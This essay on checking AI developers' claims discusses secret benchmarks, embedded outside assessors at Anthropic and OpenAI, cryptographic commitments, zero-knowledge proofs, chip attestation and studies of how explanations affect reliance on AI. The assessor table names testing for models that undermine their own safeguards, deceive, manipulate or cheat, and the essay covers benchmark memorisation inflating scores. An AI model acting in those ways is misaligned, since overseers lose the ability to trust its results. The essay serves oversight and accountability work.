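A staged release is less precisely targeted than a report to a software owner. The report goes to the one organisation that can fix the flaw, but a hacking model can find flaws in anybody's software, including that of a small clinic that will never be an approved customer. Independent researchers without access also can't check whether the model is as dangerous as its developer claims. This matters because OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a model too powerful for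 general release may impress investors as well as worry governments.

### Keeping a test secret

Outsiders need a benchmark's questions to check a score properly, and they can also find mistakes in the questions once they are published. In 2024 a team led from the University of Edinburgh re-examined MMLU, a popular exam for language models, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed.

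Once the questions are online, though, they can end up in the training data of later models. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new questions and has memorised the answers to a quarter of a published test. Its score is

25% + (75% × 60%) = 70%

which puts it ahead of a better model that solves 68% and has memorised nothing. Researchers at Scale AI looked for this effect in 2024 by writing more than 1,000 new problems in the style of a well-known set of school maths questions. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, though the leading models showed little difference.

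Test makers therefore often keep some questions secret and compare a model's scores on the two parts. This works only if the secret part is large enough. For a model that solves a share p of n questions, the typical chance variation in its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.6 and 50 secret questions, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so chance could easily explain a drop from 70% to 60%. With 400 questions it is about 2.4 points, and memorisation becomes a much more likely explanation.

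Test questions are also hard to keep secret. Testing a commercial model normally means sending the questions to the developer's computers and trusting the developer not to train on them. Sometimes the developer already has them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a difficult maths test from the research group Epoch AI. In January 2025, a month after OpenAI announced a record score on the test, Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was keeping some back as a check. Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated, but it had access to problems that its competitors had not seen.

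A reasonable compromise is to publish a few sample questions, keep the rest secret, and release each set when a new one replaces it. Outsiders can then look for errors in the old questions, although only after people have relied on the scores. Releasing old questions doesn't work for tests of dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a virus, because the questions may still be dangerous after they are replaced.

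### Sound reasons and convenient ones

Kochetkov repeats a definition of "strategic opacity" as developers hiding how a system works to avoid accountability. A company that does this will rarely admit it, and security is a convenient excuse. Outsiders can still ask how much the information would help an attacker who already knows what is public. The method used to find the December weaknesses would help a great deal, and much more than the exact dates of the discoveries. An attacker might infer from the dates how quickly a model can find weaknesses, but the public would also learn how long the companies and the government waited before warning anyone.

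Showing raw traces to a smaller audience may also be enough. Fear of copying is a good reason not to show them to every customer, but a poor reason to withhold them from an assessor or a court.

A good reason for secrecy should also make clear when the secrecy can end. Anthropic and OpenAI have not set a date for publishing their methods. Publishing them as soon as the companies finish moving their own systems to new encryption would probably be too early, because other organisations will still be using the old encryption and anyone who has stored old messages could use the methods to read them. But the companies could promise to publish the dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms by then, and withhold the methods for longer.

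It also matters who outside the company has checked its claims. For the lattice results, CIRG could examine the mathematics and publish its own estimate of the danger. The December weaknesses have had some outside confirmation. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid. But the agency had learned of it from the US through classified channels, and Whitehouse said questions about why the details were still secret were "for NSA".

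## Can a claim about an AI system be checked without publishing the evidence?

When Whitehouse vouched for the new weakness in encryption, the public had to trust someone who had seen evidence they could not. AI companies have begun to use a similar arrangement for their safety claims, in which an outside assessor reads confidential material and reports on it. A company can also use cryptography to prove a statement about a file or calculation without revealing the file or calculation itself. These proofs require much less trust than an assessor's report, but they settle only narrow claims, while assessors can take on broad questions.

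### Six METR employees at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace in its offices. They have about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish all the relevant information, because some could help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training details, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

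METR writes its own reports, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can make METR remove information in certain predefined categories, and Anthropic decides what belongs in them. METR may tell readers when it has removed something and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Donations fund METR, though AI companies also give it free use of their models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Redactions had mattered much less in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early that year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that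 none of the redacted information was important to the evaluators' conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

The public learned something new even from the redacted report. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement wasn't false, but only someone who had read both versions could see how much it left out.

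### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four organisations the company chose in November, each of which has a specific task.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own safeguards | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
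| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, with no published results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models in training | Mainly informs OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the pilot's terms and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for compute and must approve the staff. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full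 text, and the public has to trust the committee to act on anything the published version leaves out.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), allows confidential information, including evidence, to be redacted, but doesn't allow redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish a claim based on what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

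OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding that the company's safety claims were wrong, because customers may be relying on those claims in the meantime.

### Auditors by the end of the year

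In September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. They have to choose these auditors a month before minimum standards for their internal controls are due.

According to Anthropic, the pledge is to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". That wording could cover an accounting firm with access to everything or a small team with six weeks and one topic. It also doesn't specify what they may publish or who pays them. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its four agreements as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord. If the government accepts this, the deadline may change little at OpenAI.

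### Can the public rely on the assessors?

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that such ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. Gyges adds that free use of Anthropic's models is worth a lot of money, that METR has only about 35 employees, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank examiners working inside banks, but a bank doesn't have the power to remove its examiners.

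METR's record offers some evidence of its independence. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote that the evidence was inadequate, criticised a staff survey for its small sample, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". An assessor that wanted to please the company would be unlikely to publish such criticism. However, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, so the criticism did the company little harm. A finding that forced Anthropic to delay a profitable model would be a much better test of METR's independence.

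Accountants who audit companies are also paid by them, but laws and professional rules limit their other ties to those companies, and they can be punished for negligence under those rules. Few such rules apply to AI assessors. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

Assessors' narrow access is a separate problem. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that none of OpenAI's four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, so an employee who knew of a hidden problem might keep quiet. OpenAI told NPR that assessors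 can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Limited access is understandable in a pilot, but if an assessor reports no problems in an area it couldn't examine, that isn't evidence that the area is safe.

An independent assessor with full access may still have nothing precise to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can disagree with their judgement and companies can't get away with choosing friendly evaluators. Anthropic's redactions in November show how hard it is to publish such evidence. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would have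 been most useful there.

### One number for 1,024 test results

A company can keep its evidence secret while ensuring that any later change to it can be detected. To do this, it publishes only a hash, the short code described earlier, of the evidence. Cryptographers call this a commitment. The company should add a long random number to the evidence before computing the hash. Otherwise, anyone who knew that a result was either "pass" or "fail" could compute both hashes and see which one matched the published one.

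If the company hashed all its results together, it would have to reveal all of them to prove one. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. The toy hash from the log example multiplies the first number by 7, adds the second and keeps the last two digits. Suppose four test results have the hashes 12, 35, 8 and 61.

- The first pair gives 7 × 12 + 35 = 119, which leaves 19.
- The second pair gives 7 × 8 + 61 = 117, which leaves 17.
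- Together these give 7 × 19 + 17 = 150, which leaves 50.

The company publishes 50, called the root. To prove the third result later, it reveals that result, its random number, and the hashes 61 and 19. A checker computes the result's hash, 8, combines it with 61 to get 17, then combines 19 with 17 to get 50. If the company had changed the result so that its hash was 9, the checker would get 57. The checker learns nothing useful about the other three results, because their random numbers stay secret.

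Proving one of four results takes two extra hashes, and each doubling of the number of results adds one more. With 1,024 results, the company can prove any one of them with 10 hashes, which take up 320 bytes if it uses SHA-256.

An assessor can use this for spot checks. Suppose a company faked 51 of its 1,024 results, about 5%, and then published the root. An assessor who then picks 60 results at random, and can recognise a fake from the full test record, has a 96% chance of finding at least one. If the company faked only one result, the chance is about 6%.

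The root doesn't show that the tests were any good. A company could commit to 1,024 easy questions, or run 1,100 tests and leave out the 76 worst results. Committing to a numbered list of planned tests before running them would make a missing result obvious, but somebody would still have to judge whether the plan covered the right dangers.

Commitments could also have helped METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI at first gave METR only a small selection of transcripts. If OpenAI had published a root for all its transcripts soon after the attack, METR could have asked for random ones by number and checked that OpenAI hadn't replaced them.

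### Proving what a secret model computed

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an AI model, the company first publishes a commitment C to its weights. It then proves that it knows weights W and a random number r for which

C = H(W, r) and y = f(W, x)

where H is the hash function, f is the model's calculation, x is the input and y is the output. The checker learns that the committed model turns x into y, but doesn't learn the weights.

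The proof relies on random checks that take much less computation than repeating the work. Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying large tables of numbers. To check a claim that A × B = C, where each letter stands for a table, a checker can pick a random column of numbers v and compare A × (B × v) with C × v. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes a billion small multiplications, while the check takes 3 million. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ, provided v is drawn from a large enough range. Zero-knowledge systems apply checks of this general kind to disguised numbers, so the checker never sees the tables.

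Such a proof would have suited the case of CK, the customer who couldn't get a phone contract. With a commitment to the rule and a proof for each score, the credit agency D&B could have shown that it used the same rule for everyone, without revealing the rule or the other people's scores that the court's expert had asked for. If the rule were a simple points score, the proof would also take little computation. But the proof would still be valid if D&B had scored CK on another woman's missed payments, and CK wouldn't learn from it why she was refused.

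The time needed to produce a proof is still a serious obstacle for language models. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang presented zkLLM, a system that took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, the largest they tested. An ordinary run takes about a second. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes, and checking it took only seconds. In 2025 another system, zkGPT, took less than 25 seconds to prove a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, zkLLM would need about 19 hours to prove one run of a model with a trillion parameters. A company could accept that delay for a disputed decision, but not for every chatbot answer.

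These systems also round the model's numbers to make the mathematics manageable, so the proof may be about a slightly different model from the one customers use. If a company only has to prove the answers that people dispute, it could use a cheaper model for the others.

### Asking the chip

Hardware attestation requires much less computation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip. When the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. An outsider can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the approved software. The software then runs in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter.

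In 2024 researchers at Phala Network, a company that sells such services, found that the protection slowed most typical language model queries on Nvidia's H100 chip by less than 7%. It hardly slowed the largest model they tested, which had 70 billion parameters. Apple uses attestation for its cloud AI service and publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it. Without that inspection, a matching hash shows only that the machine is running the same unknown program as before.

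The weakness is that everyone has to trust the hardware. In October 2025 researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between processor and memory. They extracted attestation keys from machines with Intel and AMD processors, which let them forge the signatures. The attack requires physical access to the machine. That may not much worry a bank renting computers in a well-guarded data centre, but an AI developer that wants to deceive an outsider about its own machines already has that access.

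### Matching the method to the claim

| Claim | Suitable check | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| "We have not changed this result since June" | Commitment | The result was true in June |
| "The same secret model scored every applicant" | Zero-knowledge proof for each score | The data about the applicants were right |
| "This machine runs the approved software" | Attestation | The chip maker, and nobody has tampered with the machine |
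| "Our public summary matches our internal results" | Assessor with full access | The assessor, and the company has shown all its files |
| "Our tests would catch a dangerous model" | Assessor's judgement, with as much published evidence as possible | The assessor's expertise, and the science of testing |

The technical methods work best for the kinds of claims in the first three rows, which a calculation can settle. They suit credit scores better than frontier models, because a credit applicant may only need to know that the lender used the same rule for everybody. The public's main questions about frontier models belong in the last two rows, and a competent person has to read the evidence to answer them because a proof can't.

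A developer can combine the methods. In the earlier example, where a model gives useful help with 3 of 10 steps towards making a virus, the developer could commit to the ten tests before running them and to the transcripts afterwards. An assessor with the right expertise could then read all ten, judge whether they were hard enough and publish the number 3 without naming the steps. If another expert later doubted the judgement, the developer could show that person the same transcripts and use the root to prove that nobody had changed them.

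## Do these practices help the people they are meant for?

An assessor can confirm that a company's claim is true, but the information helps people only if they find it, understand it and make better decisions because of it. So far, these practices seem to meet the needs of AI's builders better than those of its users. Explanations often make people more likely to agree with an AI, but only sometimes help them notice its mistakes.

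### What users want and can't find

Smith and colleagues, whose survey found that users, builders and policymakers largely agree on the aims of transparency, also asked how well current practice reflects their needs. The team then listed 13 features, such as source citations, privacy information and independent audits. Respondents rated the importance of each and reported whether an AI tool they used offered it. With importance on a scale from 0 to 100, the team calculated

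gap = importance − percentage who said the feature was available

| | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice reflects their needs "very well" | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Average importance of the features | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Average availability | 47% | 65% | 60% |
| Gap for confidence indicators | 55 | 29 | 30 |
| Know of system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

All three groups wanted the features about equally, so users had larger gaps because they could find fewer of them. They most missed an indicator of how confident the AI is in an answer. Every group also had some of its largest gaps in information about training data and the developer's standing instructions to the model.

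Builders may know better than users where to find information. For example, 80% of builders said that privacy information was available, compared with 66% of users, although companies usually put it in policies and settings menus that anyone can open. If that explains the gap, publishing more documents of the same kind won't help users much.

The survey has several weaknesses. Two thirds of the respondents lived in the United States or South Africa, and only 12 came from countries poorer than the World Bank's upper-middle-income group. Nobody checked whether the features were really missing, and 121 people couldn't say whether their tool had independent audits. Respondents could also call a feature important without giving up another. When they had to pick three, their choices depended on the question asked. Only 12% of users wanted a statement of the tool's limits after asking about the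 magnetic North Pole, but 44% did after asking about a headache.

### One bedroom and three bathrooms

People may also want information that doesn't improve their decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula with its weights, much like the lender's rule, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but both versions gave practically identical predictions for the test apartments, so any difference between the groups had to come from the presentation.

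People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, even on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were.

The team also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

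The formula probably took up attention that participants needed for the apartment itself. In the later experiments, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. People who had estimated the price before they saw the model also corrected its mistakes better than those in the earlier experiments.

This doesn't refute Rudin's case for readable models. The participants were ordinary people making quick estimates, whereas an expert with time to study the formula could find and fix the fault. But a company can't assume that showing its staff the weights will help them catch more errors.

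### Better decisions or only more agreement?

Many earlier experiments seemed to show that explanations help people make better decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one test on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI's help about 75%, and the AI alone 87%, so using the AI without people would have given the most accurate decisions.

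Bansal's team therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 participants. On beer reviews, people alone judged 82% correctly and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. When the team also highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, the result was practically the same, at 88%.

Explanations raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, on beer reviews and on questions from a law school admission test. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there.

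A rise in accuracy doesn't prove that an explanation has improved anyone's judgement. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an explanation makes people 5 percentage points more likely to agree with it whether it is right or wrong. They make 4 more correct decisions in the 80 cases where the AI is right and 1 fewer in the 20 where it is wrong. Overall, they get 3 more cases right without becoming any better at telling good advice from bad.

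Something similar may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). With explanations, people followed 74.6% of the correct advice, up from 69.9%. They overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice, down from 40.0%, but that change is small enough to be chance.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a much better result, again with law school admission questions. Participants who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also saw an explanation written by a language model got 72.5%. Those with explanations followed correct advice more often (89.2% of the time instead of 62.5%) and more often answered correctly when the advice was wrong (47.5% instead of 27.5%). These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people with explanations did better than the AI alone.

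The task may explain this success. Everything needed to answer such a question is on the page, so a reader can check each step of an argument against the text. A loan officer told that an applicant's short time at her address counted against her has no such way to check whether the applicant will repay. Even on the law questions, participants failed to recover from more than half of the wrong advice.

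Results from medical studies are also mixed. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, explanations improved performance in 5 of 13 studies, had no effect in 6 and made it worse in 2. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports better diagnoses in 23 of 34 studies. But some of those studies seem to have compared doctors who had an AI with explanations to doctors who had no AI, so the AI's answer alone might have produced the improvement.

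### People need to learn when the AI is wrong

Researchers who combine many experiments often use a measure called Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the typical spread of results. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) found that people with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.53), so the average person with help outperformed about 70% of those without it. But people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier analysis of 106 experiments, also found that they did worse, but by a smaller margin.

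In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the earlier data to see whether the results depended on participants being told the correct answer after each case. When participants got explanations but weren't told the answers, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When participants got both, the combination seemed to do better (g = 0.3), though the estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no benefit.

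This is a reason to run new experiments, but it doesn't prove that feedback makes explanations work, because only 10 of the 74 studies gave any participants feedback and none compared people with and without it. Bansal's participants got feedback after every case, and explanations still helped them no more than the AI's confidence score alone.

Feedback seems to help people notice a bad adviser. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which people without feedback kept relying on a language model that was always wrong. In the final rounds, people who had been unsure of their answers changed them in response to the model 89% of the time, and people who had been confident did so 44% of the time. Among confident people who learned that the model was consistently unhelpful, the figure fell to 21%.

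Feedback is scarce in the decisions where the law most often requires explanations. A lender may wait years to see whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### The price of an honest label

Readers and customers often get a simpler kind of transparency, a label or notice that AI was involved. Policymakers seem to value such labels more than the people who see them do. In Smith's survey, about a third of policymakers prioritized knowing when something is AI-generated, compared with 13–15% of users and builders.

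Labels can reduce sales for the companies that use them. In 2019 Xueming Luo and colleagues reported an experiment in which a financial company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as much as the company's skilled staff. When it disclosed at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80%.

In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by a human. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. Readers tended to assume that AI had written the labelled headlines without human supervision, so a label that described what the human did might be fairer.

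Labels don't necessarily protect readers from persuasion either. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found in 2025 that AI-written messages about public policies changed people's views about as much with an AI label as without one.

The same year, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann published 13 experiments on people and organisations that admitted using AI in their work. Admitting it lowered trust compared with saying nothing, even when disclosure was compulsory. But trust fell further when somebody else exposed their AI use.

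This gives a dishonest person a simple calculation. If admitting AI use costs d points of trust, exposure costs e points and the chance of exposure is p, silence pays whenever

p × e < d

With d = 10 and e = 15, staying silent is the better strategy unless the chance of exposure is above two thirds. That chance is probably far lower for a text that somebody has edited. Labelling laws such as the EU's add penalties for those who are caught, but they can't do much if nobody detects the violation. A newspaper that labels its articles honestly may also lose readers to one that doesn't.

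### How much should builders show?

Builders need more detail than almost anyone else. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who had built systems in which several AI agents work together. One wanted to know what information an agent had at every moment, because that was where errors could get in. Another thought it was too early to show users the inner workings, and a third wanted products to come with a list of what they can't do.

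The researchers conclude that details meant for developers may overwhelm or confuse users, while a summary for users may leave out what a compliance audit needs. They didn't test either claim, but the apartment experiments support the first. In two of them, people who saw the eight-feature formula made larger errors than people who saw the shorter formula or no formula.

One participant said that customers need transparency before they build their business around a system, but early on they mainly want proof that it works. Another said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong, which may be too late if nobody kept a log.

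Another interviewee had tried showing users how confident the model was in its reply, which is what users in Smith's survey missed most. A confidence score is useful only if it is accurate. Bansal's team had to correct its model's scores before showing them to anyone, because they poorly reflected how often the model was right.

### Starting from the question

Several proposals reverse the usual order and start with what a particular audience needs to know. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) want information to be honest, understandable to the recipient, and relevant to what they have seen the system do. Allison-Hope and Wallace borrow a test from financial reporting: a company must disclose a fact if omitting it could change the reader's decision. Wallace's employer, the Partnership on AI, has published draft recommendations that apply this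 test to what companies say about AI in their financial and other public reports.

Brännström and colleagues offer the most detailed method. For each role's questions, they check whether the system contains an answer and whether that role can reach it. The recruitment tool they studied interviews applicants by chat, scores each answer and ranks the applicants. They compared three ways in which the municipality could use it:

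- The tool checks only the basic requirements, and staff assess everyone who meets them.
- The tool's ranking replaces the scores that staff used to bring to their selection meeting.
- The ranking alone decides who gets an interview with a person.

With the same software, a recruiter can fully answer the question "Does this candidate meet the criteria?" under the first option, but only partly under the second. Under the third, the recruiter can't answer it at all for applicants whom the tool ranked too low. A vendor therefore can't certify its product as transparent without knowing how the customer will use it.

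The team also found two gaps that affected several roles. The tool sent some applicants' answers to outside human assessors without marking which scores came from them, and the municipality kept poor records of its selection meetings, a problem that predated the AI. After the assessment, the municipality began to log informal decisions, and the vendor had to disclose which applicants a human had scored.

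The method checks whether an answer exists and whether the person can get it, but not whether they would understand it. The results also depend on the researchers' judgements, and Brännström co-owns the firm that the municipality paid for the assessment.

### One hiring tool, four audiences

The study didn't include the public as a role, but residents have a claim to know how their municipality hires. The table lists suggestions for what each audience should get if the municipality uses the ranking to decide whom to interview.

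| Audience | Main question | What it should get |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Why was I rejected, and was there a mistake? | The criteria in advance; afterwards, the step at which they failed, their own answers and scores, who or what scored them, and a person to appeal to |
| Employer | Should we trust this ranking? | The answers behind each score, warnings about unusual cases, and evidence of how past rankings turned out |
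| Auditor | Did the process follow the rules and treat people fairly? | Complete logs, every version of the questions and scoring rules, and permission to rerun cases |
| Public | Should the municipality use this tool? | Its purpose, how many people it rejects without human review, results for different groups, and the auditor's findings |

Applicants need some of this information before the interview, and a notice that AI is in use would not include it. The tool doesn't use CVs for scoring, so someone who leaves out a qualification because it is on her CV may lose points. It also scores each answer separately, although the chat feels like a conversation with one interviewer. An applicant who writes "as I explained above" could get a low score for an answer that a human would have understood.

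She shouldn't get other applicants' answers, which are private. The municipality could also reasonably withhold the detailed scoring key if it plans to reuse the questions.

The apartment experiments suggest that the municipality's recruiters should judge some applicants themselves before seeing the ranking. The municipality also has to check some of the applicants it would otherwise reject, because it won't learn how good they were any other way. It could interview ten randomly chosen low-ranked applicants in each large recruitment round. If three of them were suitable, the tool would probably be rejecting many good people, though the municipality would need several rounds to estimate how many.

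The auditor should test the tool directly, as the examiner of a bank's loan model should. For example, they could add a language learner's grammatical mistakes to good answers, resubmit them, and see whether the scores fall. The public doesn't need the individual records, but it should get the results of such tests, including unfavorable ones.

The municipality should test its rejection letters too. It could give volunteers a file with a planted error, such as an answer that belongs to another applicant, and count how many find the error with the new letter and how many with the old one. Asking volunteers whether the letter seemed clear would not be enough, because in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who felt they understood an AI system better also tended to rely on it when they shouldn't have.
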